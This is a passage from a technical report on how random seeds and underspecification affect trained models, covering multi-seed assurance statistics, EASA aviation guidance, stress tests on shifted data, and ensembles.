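| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 0.97 |
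| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 0.83 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 0.31 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 0.73 |

Accuracy had a much smaller standard deviation, 0.057 points for the digit networks and 0.198 for the Mars networks, partly because Le and Cao stopped training each network when its test accuracy reached a fixed threshold. They also chose values of ε at which the share of images with a proof falls steeply. For the digit networks, the average share fell by about 59 points between ε = 0.006 and ε = 0.008, so a network that tolerates changes about a seventh larger than another could score about 30 points higher. The verification program had five minutes per image, so an image may lack a proof only because the program ran out of time.

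Networks trained specifically for certification vary much less. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), the standard deviation across ten seeds was between 0.56 and 2.45 points, using two architectures on two image collections at a much larger ε. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) covers classifiers that take a vote over many noisy copies of each image. Across five seeds, the standard deviation of the average change they could provably tolerate was at most 4 percent of its mean. Le and Cao's networks had no such training, which weakens their argument that seed variation casts doubt on the gains of up to 9.85 points in 11 papers on certified robustness. They are right that those papers should have reported the variation.

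Le and Cao consider the argument that a developer can keep the seed with the most proofs, since the proofs concern that specific network. They object that this treats the seed as a setting to tune after validation. Their objection is a good reason not to present the best seed's score as typical of the method. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, for example, the main result for one network trained on digits was 74 percent, the best of ten seeds, while the average was 70.7. The researchers had tuned the training settings on that seed. When they reused the settings on pictures of clothing, the same seed scored 40.4 percent, slightly below the average of 41.5. But choosing a network for its score does not make its individual proofs any less valid.

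They also object that a large gain from changing the seed gives little confidence that the network has learned the structure of the problem. This is a fair concern about every input the proofs do not cover, but it does not affect the images that have proofs.

The evidence is mixed on the argument that a seed that happens to do well on some images may not do well on new ones. The digit networks' advantages clearly carried over from one half to the other. The Mars correlation of 0.31 is too uncertain to support either side, because with only ten networks the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.8. At the largest ε, where the spread was well above what chance could produce, the correlation was 0.73.

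Choosing the seed with the most proofs is therefore defensible if the developer selects it on one set of images and reports the share proved on another. Both tasks used small networks and 28-by-28-pixel images, so how much larger systems would benefit is unknown.

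## Multi-seed evaluation as assurance evidence

The 3/n limit applies to the failure rate of one frozen model. A developer can also estimate how often the pipeline produces an acceptable model by retraining it with many seeds and testing each resulting model. The arithmetic is the same, except that n is the number of training runs instead of the number of test cases.

### From passing runs to a failing share

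Take a requirement that a model either meets or misses, such as an error rate below 10 percent on photographs from a new camera. If n runs with randomly drawn seeds all meet it, the 95 percent upper limit on the failing share, meaning the share of the pipeline's runs that miss the requirement, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all passing | Upper limit on the failing share |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
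| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single miss raises the limit considerably. If nine runs out of ten pass, it is 39 percent.

Larger test sets do not lower these limits. Testing each of ten models on a million photographs would settle whether each one meets the requirement, but ten passes would still leave a limit of 26 percent. Studies that fine-tune very large language models usually use two or three seeds, and a pipeline that fails more than half the time could still produce three passes. Rare behaviour takes far more runs to find. A developer would have to train about 1,500 agents to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the preference that only one of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's 512 maze agents showed.

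The limit assumes that the developer set the requirement before seeing the results and counted every run. Dropping a run because it "went wrong" makes the remaining runs an unrepresentative sample. The developer can avoid this by writing the rule for discarding runs into the pipeline, and the limit then applies to the runs that pass the rule. All the runs use the same training data, so the limit does not cover retraining on new data.

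### What the other runs add to the case for one model

If the shipped model is one more run with a randomly drawn seed, then before anyone tests it, the probability that it misses the requirement equals the share of runs that fail. Testing the model directly changes that probability. Suppose that 5 percent of a pipeline's runs have some defect, and that a test of the frozen model catches the defect nine times in ten and never flags a sound model. Of 1,000 models, 50 have the defect. Five of those pass the test, along with 950 sound models, so a model that passes has about a 0.5 percent chance of being defective. If half of all runs had the defect, 50 defective models would pass along with 500 sound ones, and the chance would be about 9 percent.

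Retraining therefore adds the most evidence when the direct test of the shipped model is weak. If that test settles whether the model meets a requirement, the other runs add nothing on that requirement, so a model that fails the test is still unacceptable even if 58 others pass. The calculation doesn't hold if the developer chose the shipped model for its score, because that model is then not a random draw from the training runs.

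Some claims need evidence from several training runs. If a developer plans to retrain regularly with new seeds, the share of runs that fail a requirement estimates the chance that the next model will fail it, which no test of the current model can show. Retraining also helps an assessor decide where to test. For example, if the runs differ widely in fog, the pipeline does not determine how a model behaves there, and the assessor should test the frozen model in fog. Runs that agree may still all fail, as McCoy and colleagues' models did on passive sentences.

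### Reporting the spread between runs

Researchers have asked for years that results be reported over multiple runs, but in 2021 computer vision papers commonly reported only one. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier et al., 2021) measured how several sources of randomness affect benchmark results, but on fairly small datasets and with 200 runs. *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021) then tested 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10, with each run taking 30 seconds. Accuracy averaged 90.02 percent with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The best and worst runs differed by 1.82 points, a gap large enough to be mistaken for a publishable improvement.

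The extreme seeds that Picard calls black swans are about as extreme as chance would make them. Ten thousand draws from a normal distribution with this standard deviation would typically span about 1.8 points. Much of that standard deviation is probably test noise, which can reach 0.22 points at this error rate according to Jordan's formula.

Picard's argument about research as a whole is stronger. Major vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, and most teams adjust their models many times before submitting. Picard points out that this amounts to a search for lucky seeds, even if unintentionally, and therefore suspects that many published results are overstated. The paper recommends varying the seed, and if possible the split between training and test data, and reporting the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum.

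A minimum and maximum mean little without the number of runs. If results follow a bell curve, the expected gap between the best and worst run is 1.7 standard deviations with three runs, 3.1 with ten and 4.5 with 50. The worst result is still useful to an assessor. If the shipped model is another random run, the chance that it does worse than the worst of n earlier runs is 1/(n + 1), or 9 percent for ten runs, whatever the shape of the curve.

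Listing every run is better still. Two of the three Greek-reasoning models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained scored about 76 and the third about 69, so the mean of 73.8 matches none of them. The full results also help explain the low score, since that model left out the requested answer line on 41 percent of questions, compared with 10 and 3 percent for the other two. The researchers suspect an occasional failure that affects roughly one run in three. But one failure in three runs is very weak evidence for that rate, because the 90 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 86 percent.

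They also report that, for several weeks, they mistakenly attributed their disappointing accuracy to the training data. They built five more datasets to fix the problem before they tried new seeds.

A report should also give the variation between training runs separately from the uncertainty due to a limited test set, as Ginjala and colleagues do. The distinction matters because a developer reduces the first by training more models and the second by collecting more test cases.

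*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a comparison of two architectures for agents that act in grid-like worlds, separates the sources further. Before the first run, the researchers wrote down the task, the training budget and the rule for choosing 30 seeds. Both architectures used the same seeds, so every comparison is between a matched pair. The analysis divides the variation in scores into four parts. Some seeds produce better agents, some maps are harder for every agent, some agents find particular maps easier than other agents do, and the same agent can get different results on the same map because its actions are partly random. With S seeds, M maps and R attempts per map, the variance of an architecture's average score is

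σ²(seed)/S + σ²(map)/M + σ²(seed × map)/(S·M) + σ²(noise)/(S·M·R)

Suppose the four standard deviations are 3, 10, 5 and 20 points. With ten seeds, 100 maps and one attempt per map, the variance is 0.9 + 1 + 0.025 + 0.4 = 2.325, so the standard error is 1.5 points. Giving every agent 100 attempts per map would require 100 times as many attempts but reduce the standard error only to 1.4, because it shrinks only the last term. Tripling the number of seeds instead would reduce it to 1.2.

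The report should name the random choices that varied, since "five seeds" can refer to different sources of randomness. In the grid-world study, the seed determined the starting weights, the order of the training maps and the agents' random actions during training. In the speech experiment, it affected only the data order and dropout. Ginjala and colleagues also report that they did not force the GPU to add numbers in a fixed order, so rounding is another possible source of variation.

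Finally, the report needs results on shifted data, because even 30 nearly equal in-distribution scores do not rule out underspecification. It also needs separate results for different groups of users, because Ginjala and colleagues found that ordinary validation can identify a run with unstable accuracy but not one that treats groups of speakers unequally.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

Ginjala and colleagues used their measurements to set a seed budget, the number of runs needed before a difference between two systems is worth interpreting. If a measure has a standard deviation of σ across seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of σ√2. A difference should therefore exceed 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ, before anyone attributes it to something other than the seed.

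With several runs of each system, smaller differences become detectable. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5 percent significance level, each system needs about

n = 2 × (2.8 × σ/d)²

runs. The table applies this to two measures of unequal treatment. The ratio divides the word error rate of the worst-served group by that of the best-served group. The normalised gap is the difference between those two rates, divided by the overall rate.

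| Measure | σ across seeds | Smallest meaningful difference between single runs | Seeds to detect a difference of 0.5 | Seeds to detect a difference of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, normalised gap | 0.108 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| Ethnicity, ratio | 0.278 | 0.77 | 5 | 2 |
| Gender, ratio | 0.193 | 0.53 | 3 | 1 |
| Accent, ratio | 1.219 | 3.38 | 94 | 24 |

Ginjala and colleagues describe the 94 seeds as "more than anyone will train" and warn that the table is accurate only to an order of magnitude. The warning is justified because, with six runs, the true σ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. The number of seeds required grows with the square of σ, so the number for accents could be under 40 or over 500.

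The accent figure is also better evidence about the measure than about how many models to train. The accent ratio correlated with the overall error rate at 0.94, and only 4 percent of its variance across seeds remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, compared with 81 percent for the normalised gap between ethnic groups. A developer who wants to know whether a system treats groups equally may learn more by choosing a better measure than by training dozens of extra models.

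Kirouane and Petrocheilos did a similar calculation for their Greek models. For a 90 percent chance of detection, they would have needed about 11 seeds per recipe to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm an effect of 3.2 points. They write that they lacked the resources for either.

These budgets are for comparing the averages of two methods, but an assessor usually has to judge one pipeline against a fixed requirement. One run of each system is enough to detect a difference of 0.5 in the normalised gap. Showing that no more than 5 percent of a pipeline's runs exceed a limit on that gap takes 59 passing runs, unless the assessor assumes more about how the results vary.

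### Cheaper substitutes and their blind spots

One such assumption is that results follow a bell curve. Statisticians then use a tolerance limit, which for ten runs lies 2.91 standard deviations from the mean. If ten models have an average error rate of 8 percent with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the limit is 9.5 percent. The developer can claim with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of runs stay below that limit. Without the assumption, a claim of this strength would take 59 runs. But the assumption tends to fail where underspecification is most serious. In Qin and colleagues' grammar experiment, the stable models scored near 0 or near 100 percent, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos may have seen an occasional collapse. Ten runs can easily miss a failure that affects one run in 20, and if they do, their standard deviation won't reflect it.

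A developer with only one run sometimes uses variation within it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, defends this in some cases. In its example of EAGLE-3, a method for speeding up text generation, stable results across prompts and settings limited the uncertainty to about two percentage points without a second seed. The guide accepts a single seed for a measured speed-up if the developer repeats the timing, but rejects it for a two-point gain in accuracy from training. That distinction is sensible for those quantities, but it is much less safe to assume in general that stable results within a run can show that seeds matter little. In the speech study, the margin of error from a single run was much narrower than the spread between runs for the worst-served group.

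Another substitute is to compare checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) studies tools that break a language model's internal activity into simpler parts. It notes that variation between checkpoints includes real progress and so can overstate the noise in any measure that is still improving. This variation may also understate the differences between seeds, because all the checkpoints come from one run and share whatever solution that run reached.

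In the same study, the researchers trained a set of similar designs with three seeds each and ranked them on 34 measures. On only nine of those measures did the same design rank first with all three seeds. Because of the cost, they used only one seed for a second set of designs, whose models were trained on five times as much text. They argue that one seed is broadly sufficient there because the designs differ much more from one another. This is plausible for choosing the best design, but it leaves unknown how much a second run of that design might differ from the first.

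Researchers who test many design choices at once can estimate noise from the results themselves. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) trained small language models in 16 configurations, switching design features on and off. The researchers first used one seed and estimated noise from the typical size of the measured effects, assuming that most features had no effect. This gave a noise estimate of 0.0102 units of loss for each effect. Repeated runs later gave a standard deviation of 0.0036 for a single run. Each effect compares the average of eight configurations with the average of the other eight, which halves the noise to about 0.0018. The first estimate was therefore more than five times too high, probably because many of the features did have an effect. Overestimating noise can hide real improvements. The estimate from repeated runs may also be inaccurate, because the configurations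 shared data streams and their errors may have been correlated.

The spread measured on a smaller version of the pipeline may not match the spread of the full one. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) studied how the variance between runs changes with the amount of training data, using Bayesian methods, which attach uncertainty estimates to a network's predictions. The variance can rise sharply over some range of data sizes, so a single run may become less reliable as the training set grows. A spread taken from someone else's experiment may not match either. In the speech study, the number of seeds needed to detect a difference of 0.5 in the ethnicity ratio fell from five to one when the training data grew from 460 to 960 hours.

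The most common way to save compute is probably to repeat only the last stage of training. Picard did this on ImageNet, starting all 50 runs of each network from the same pretrained weights, and found standard deviations of only about 0.1 points. Picard warns that this design understates the variation. In Yang and Park's small models, the pretraining seed mattered far more than the fine-tuning seed. Still, repeated fine-tuning is good evidence for a developer who will only fine-tune that one pretrained model, as long as the report states this restriction.

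When the budget covers only a few extra training runs, someone assessing a single frozen model will usually learn more by testing that model on difficult inputs. Even if five extra runs all pass, the share of runs that would fail could still be as high as 45 percent, and the money spent on training them might have covered thousands of new test cases.

### What aviation guidance asks about training variation

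Certifying conventional aircraft software depends partly on evidence about how it was developed. Engineers trace each piece of code back to a requirement, and a disciplined process is a reason to trust the resulting program. However, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a standard that the two bodies are drafting, explains that nobody can trace the low-level design of a trained model directly to the system's requirements. Regulators have responded by asking for assurance about the learning process. Underspecification weakens this evidence, and retraining the model is the natural way to measure how much.

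The most detailed published requests come from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the second issue of its concept paper on AI, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It lists objectives for the developer and suggests ways to meet each one. Five of the objectives concern, or could easily seem to concern, variation between runs.

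| Objective | What the developer should provide | Connection with the seed |
|---|---|---|
| LM-02 | Requirements for training, including how to set the starting weights and what level of stability is acceptable | Direct, but the developer chooses the levels |
| LM-07-SL | Evidence that the training process is reproducible | Suggested methods resample the data |
| LM-08 | Proof that the model's estimated bias and variance meet the requirements | Measured on training error |
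| LM-11 | An analysis of the learning algorithm's stability | Random starting weights are an optional topic |
| LM-12 | Tests of the trained model's stability when its inputs change slightly | None; this concerns the frozen model |

"Reproducible" in LM-07-SL could mean that a rerun returns identical weights, which a developer can achieve by fixing the seed and the order of additions. EASA's explanation suggests a stricter meaning. EASA advises choosing a model type complex enough for the task but not so complex that its results vary greatly with the training data, and suggests estimating that variation with techniques such as training on different subsets of the data. Changing the data would also change how a deep network's training unfolds, so these techniques would reveal some of the variation that seeds cause. But a developer who looks only at validation error would still miss other differences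 between the models.

LM-08 is the clearest example of this problem, because EASA proposes to calculate bias and variance from errors on the training data. In the two-feature example, both would be zero even though runs A and B behave very differently at (1, 0).

LM-11 comes closest to requiring a multi-seed evaluation. It mainly covers changes to the training data, such as replaced examples, added noise and wrong labels, but EASA adds that developers "may also" consider other sources of instability, including random starting weights, the optimisation method and the tuning of settings. The objective does not specify how many runs to do or which behaviour to compare. A developer could reasonably claim to have met it by reporting that validation accuracy varied by 0.1 points over five seeds.

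A separate objective, LM-13, already calls for tests of the trained model in adverse conditions such as snow and fog. Running those tests on every model in the LM-11 analysis, not just the one that will fly, would reveal much of what a validation score misses. If all 59 runs passed, the developer could also claim that at most 5 percent of the pipeline's runs fail in those conditions.

The guidance also describes training and validation as steps that a developer may repeat until a model performs as expected. EASA warns that developers who change the data or the training after the final test may need a new test set, which protects the estimate for the frozen model. An assessor would still need to know how many attempts the developer made. If only one run in ten meets the requirements, 20 attempts have an 88 percent chance of producing at least one success, and the successful model's records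 would look the same as those from a pipeline that nearly always works. Under LM-05, developers should document the result of training, including the loss curves, and extending those records to every attempt would take little extra work.

EASA's research reports provide some of the background. The discussion of stability in LM-11 draws on a 2020 report that EASA wrote with Daedalean, a company that develops neural networks for aircraft. Its sequel, Daedalean and EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021), develops a W-shaped process in which engineers verify the learning process and then verify the model again on its final hardware. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) tested methods for meeting the harder objectives on three aviation tasks, including speech recognition for air traffic control. Its work on stability concerns whether a trained model keeps performing well when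 its inputs are noisy or corrupted. This is valuable evidence about a frozen model, but a model can be stable in this sense even if the next training run would produce one that behaves quite differently.

None of this guidance is binding yet. EASA published the second issue of its concept paper in March 2024 to explain what it expects, and can refer to it in individual certification projects. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act (EASA, 2026). In June 2026 it proposed a third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with little or no human involvement. EASA took comments on the proposal until August 12.

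The SAE and EUROCAE standard is also unfinished. In August 2025 the two bodies aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026. The first edition will cover only supervised models that stop learning before deployment, and will exclude the two most critical of aviation's five assurance levels. Material on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

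According to the 2025 presentation on the seventh draft, a deployed model is software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A pipeline's pass rate can support the part of the assurance case that rests on the learning process, but it cannot establish whether a particular set of weights is correct and qualified.

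## Stress tests as evidence

An assessor can run a stress test on a frozen model, whereas a pass rate across training runs describes the pipeline. The test needs an explicit requirement that the model could fail to meet. Developers leave many requirements unstated, and *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* describes three kinds of stress test for checking them.

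### Subgroups, shifted data and paired inputs

A stratified test splits the ordinary test data into subgroups and scores each one separately. In the skin-condition experiment, only 109 of about 4,100 test images showed skin type V, so a model could get all of them wrong and lose less than three percentage points of overall accuracy. The requirement for each subgroup has to be specific enough to check, such as "accuracy is at least 85 percent for every skin type" rather than "the model should work for everyone."

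A shifted test uses inputs from a new source or in an altered form. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors for driving on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. To test the requirement that a car detect objects well in bad weather, they measured the percentage by which the detection score fell from its clear-weather level. The largest fall was 62.9 percent, at night. The clear and adverse scenes came from different datasets, though, so differences in camera or location may explain part of the fall.

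A contrastive test changes one detail of an input and compares the two outputs. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2021), Young, Fernandez and colleagues rotated and flipped photographs of skin lesions and adjusted their brightness and contrast. These changes should not affect a diagnosis, but they led a model that matched dermatologists on standard measures to give false positives or false negatives for 6.5 to 22 percent of lesions, depending on the dataset. In one dataset, 79 lesions had several photographs from the same clinic, and the model gave conflicting predictions for 24 of them. Such a test can reveal errors even without a confirmed diagnosis, because two contradictory answers about one lesion cannot both be right.

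Some stress tests change the input in a way that should change the output. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 medical questions with one that matched a different answer, and left the text unchanged. The accuracy of GPT-5, then a leading model, fell from 83.3 to 51.7 percent. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to interpret, but a model that read them properly would probably not have lost so much accuracy.

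### Telling equally accurate models apart

Stress tests can reveal differences between models that ordinary test scores don't show. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 both scored about 84.8 percent on a set of medical questions that included images. When Gu and colleagues removed the images, Gemini's score fell to 74.9 percent, while o3's fell only to 82.7 percent.

It is less obvious which result is better. Gemini may have used the images more, as a diagnostic model should, or o3 may have been better at working from the text. On 175 questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image, GPT-4o scored 3.4 percent when the image was missing. Guessing would be expected to score 20 percent, but GPT-4o often refused to answer, which was arguably the right response. A stress-test score is therefore useful as assurance only if someone has decided beforehand what the model should do.

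In their preprint, D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result describes one trained model, not its architecture or learning algorithm. That suits someone assessing a frozen model, but it is a drawback for researchers comparing methods. Mahin and colleagues trained each detector with a single seed, so their ranking of architectures might change if they retrained with different seeds.

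### Results on one test rarely carry over to another

An assessor cannot run every possible test, so it matters whether a model that does well on one test is likely to do well on others. D'Amour and colleagues checked this with their 100 BERT models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the rank correlations between the models' scores on seven stress tests.

| | Length | Negation | Spelling | Word overlap | Numbers | HANS |
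|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Length | | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Negation | | | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Spelling | | | | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Word overlap | | | | | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Numbers | | | | | | 0.0 |

Sixteen of the 21 correlations are between −0.2 and 0.2, which chance alone could produce with 100 models. The highest, 0.5, is between two tests that both add a meaningless phrase to a sentence. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.1 means a model in the top half on one test has about a 53 percent chance of being in the top half on the other.

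Noisy scores can also produce low correlations, but noise does not explain all of these. The researchers ran most of the tests in two versions, one with sentences from the same genres as the training data and one with sentences from other genres. The correlation between versions was 0.8 for both the antonym test and the spelling test, so both measure something stable. Correcting for the remaining noise would raise the correlation between antonyms and spelling only from 0.2 to about 0.25. The length test is less reliable, with a correlation of only 0.3 between its versions, so its low correlations with other tests are weaker evidence.

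As with the genetic predictors, the correlations would probably be higher across a wider mix of weak and strong models, but an assessor has to judge one run. Newer systems show signs of the same problem. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports that no model was best on all three dimensions measured, and that extra training on medical data made models less logically stable and less fair.

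### How many images a rare camera needs

Stress tests often concern rare conditions, for which data are scarce. Suppose a clinic wants evidence that a frozen model is more than 90 percent accurate on images from a rare type of camera. The assessor accepts a 5 percent chance of passing a model whose accuracy is only 90 percent, and wants an 80 percent chance of passing one whose accuracy is 95 percent. The number of images needed is about

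n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.95 × 0.05)) / 0.05]² ≈ 183

The square roots are the standard deviations of a single answer at the two accuracies, and the 0.05 in the denominator is the difference between those accuracies. The values 1.645 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to 5 and 80 percent. The model passes if it makes no more than 11 mistakes. Distinguishing 94 from 95 percent accuracy with the same method would take about 3,300 images.

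If the camera supplies 1 percent of a clinic's images, a random sample would need about 18,300 images to include 183 from that camera, so it is much easier to collect them deliberately.

When a model must pass several tests, each test needs more images. A model that is 95 percent accurate in every condition would have only an 11 percent chance of passing all ten of a set of independent tests of this size. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes about 350 images per condition.

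Published stress tests often fall short of these numbers. The retinal experiment had 287 images from the unfamiliar camera, enough for one comparison of this kind. But the driving test by Mahin and colleagues included only 23 buses in fog and 22 trucks at night. If a detector found 20 of 22 trucks, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71 to 99 percent. Mahin and colleagues conclude that buses are the class most sensitive to weather, but their test had only 348 buses across all four conditions, compared with 13,702 cars.

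### Failures that nobody thought to test

A stress test covers only the failures that someone anticipated. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) names this as a main limitation of current practice, since developers have to predict which shifts will occur. They may also simulate a shift badly even when they predict it correctly.

Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, compared simulated shifts with real ones. They trained classifiers to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from one manufacturer's scanners, then tested them on X-rays from another's. Developers commonly simulate such a shift by altering the brightness, contrast, sharpness or blur of images from the original scanners. Results from the best of these simple tests had a correlation of only 0.30 with the real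 change in performance, and all of the tests underestimated the real drops. They also trained a generative model to redraw each X-ray as if the other manufacturer's scanner had taken it. Results on the redrawn images had a correlation of 0.93 with the real change.

That figure overstates how well the method compares models. It pools results from nine classifiers under each of two shifts, one in which real performance fell and one in which it rose. Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently two measures order pairs of results, was 0.49. A test that always told the two shifts apart but ordered the classifiers within each at random would average 0.53. The redrawn images therefore showed which change of scanner was harmful, but probably not which classifier's performance would fall most, which an assessor of an underspecified pipeline also needs to know. The generative model had also learned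 from images taken by both scanners, so it could not have simulated a scanner that nobody had used yet.

Some failures are unrelated to the images. The Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms that it developed and uses. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that weekly use of two of them dropped to zero. In one case, staff had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the hospital's software no longer sent those scans to the algorithm. Testing the algorithm on images would not have detected this failure.

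### Choosing models by their stress-test scores

A developer who retrains until a model passes a stress test is using that test for validation. The chosen model may truly be better at that task, but its score is no longer independent evidence. The low correlations in the table also suggest that choosing the best of 100 models on antonyms would have almost no effect on how well the chosen model does on HANS.

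Ordinary reuse of a test may inflate scores only slightly. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and compared choosing settings on separate validation data with choosing them on the test. Choosing on the test raised average scores by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on a small language task. In 35 of 40 comparisons, the increase was smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs, and the top-ranked model never changed.

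Leaderboard rankings survive because every model gains a similar amount, but an assessor deciding whether to approve a model compares its score with a fixed requirement, and two extra points could let it pass when it would otherwise fail. Fregonara and colleagues chose among only 30 random configurations at a time, and warn that methods that learn from earlier results could inflate scores more.

Developers who see separate scores on many stress tests have more ways to exploit chance. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) calculate how large a test must be to keep its best scores accurate after k submissions, even if each submission responds to earlier results. With a fixed, small number of criteria, the required size grows in proportion to log k. Once the number of criteria reaches roughly log k, it grows in proportion to √k in the worst case. Going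 from 100 to 10,000 submissions therefore doubles the required size in the first case and can multiply it by ten in the second.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two models and using the feedback to build a final entry. When the feedback gave a separate score for each task, the entry that came first on the reused questions failed to come first on fresh ones in 95 percent of trials. With a single overall score, this happened in 49 percent of trials. They leave open how often this problem arises in normal development. An assessor can avoid this problem by keeping some stress tests secret until the weights are frozen.

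A stress test can also lose its value even if no one uses it to select models. ImageNet-C, the set of corrupted photographs that D'Amour and colleagues used, was unlike the training data common when it was created. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that images from the web already include blur, noise and compression damage, so a model trained on them may do well on ImageNet-C because its training data contained similar damage. They designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiles of other pictures. Among nine models trained on web images, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 27 points on the new set, compared with about 10 on older sets. The new distortions help distinguish between models, but they are unlikely to occur in ordinary photographs.

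### Stress-tested models in use

The best evidence that testing on shifted data can support a deployed model comes from eye screening. Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease has screened more than 600,000 patients in India. Before and during that screening, researchers tested the system on patients in several countries, including in a Thai study that used a dozen camera models. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, then checked its performance on a random sample of 4,537 patients from 45 sites, photographed with three makes of camera. The system detected 97.0 percent of severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4 percent of the other patients. It rated four severe cases as moderate but still referred them to a doctor.

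These results do not contradict the retinal experiment with ten seeds, because they concern a product that had passed many more tests than the research precursor used in that experiment. The product also avoided some difficult inputs by rejecting 20.9 percent of the images as too poor to grade, while the specialists rejected 13.1 percent. Patients with such images went to a doctor. The accuracy figures cover only gradable images on which three specialists agreed, so they may be somewhat too high.

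Other products for the same task have done much worse. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested several systems for public screening in India. The share of diseased eyes that a system detected ranged from 59.7 to 97.7 percent, and the share of healthy eyes that it cleared ranged from 14 to 96 percent. A buyer would therefore learn a great deal by testing each product on local images before choosing one.

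None of these studies shows that a particular stress-test score predicts how often a model will fail in use. Showing this would require stress-testing many frozen models, deploying them and counting their failures. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on medical AI after development, finds that direct evidence from monitoring systems in use is still limited and that the strongest evidence comes from a few studies, mostly in wealthy countries.

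## Ensembles as a remedy

A developer who has trained several models can combine them in an ensemble instead of choosing one. The ensemble can average their outputs, use disagreement between them as a warning, or give no answer when they conflict. Each use needs its own evidence, because an ensemble can do one well and another poorly.

### Averaging the outputs

In the two-feature example, averaging runs A and B gives the weights (0.5, 0.5). The error at (1, 0) is then 0.5, between run A's 0.1 and run B's 0.9. Averaging more runs would not help if the random starting weights favour neither feature, because the average then settles at (0.5, 0.5), while the correct weights are (1, 0).

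An appendix to *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* measures the same trade-off on the 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers. It compares the best single model on each test with averages over groups of different sizes. On ordinary photographs, accuracy improved substantially as the groups grew. It also improved on the stress tests, but larger groups were needed to beat the best single model, and on pixelated images even the average of all 50 did not beat it.

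The spread between runs explains much of this. The best of 50 draws from a bell curve is typically about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. On ordinary images that is only 0.25 points, which averaging can easily gain, but on pixelated images it is 5.4 points. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that choosing a good model may therefore be a better response to underspecification than averaging. But a developer can choose the best model for pixelated images only by testing on them. Averaging requires no such test, so it remains useful against unanticipated shifts.

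Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) popularised deep ensembles, which average the predictions of networks that differ only in their seed. Later work credited these ensembles with unusual robustness to distribution shift. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* by comparing ensembles of four networks with more than 200 single networks. The ensembles did better on shifted images than their own members, but no better than a single network with the same accuracy on ordinary images. This also held for ensembles that mixed architectures. In one comparison, a single wider network matched an ensemble of four smaller ones on both ordinary and shifted images, and both improved on a single smaller network mostly on the same images.

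A developer who only wants accuracy can therefore often train one larger network instead of an ensemble. But that network is still only one of many models its training pipeline could have produced, whereas an ensemble averages out part of the random seed's effect.

A larger model is also not always enough. Kim and colleagues trained language models on only 200 million tokens and extrapolated that the loss would fall to 3.43 if they kept enlarging a single model. It would fall to 3.34 if they instead averaged ever more models with 300 million parameters, or to 3.27 with settings tuned for the ensemble. Three models were enough to beat 3.43. One explanation they discuss is that a single network tends to learn one of several features that would each work, and separate runs learn different ones. If so, averaging helps because the pipeline is underspecified. However, they measured loss on text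 like the training text, so the result is little evidence about performance under distribution shift.

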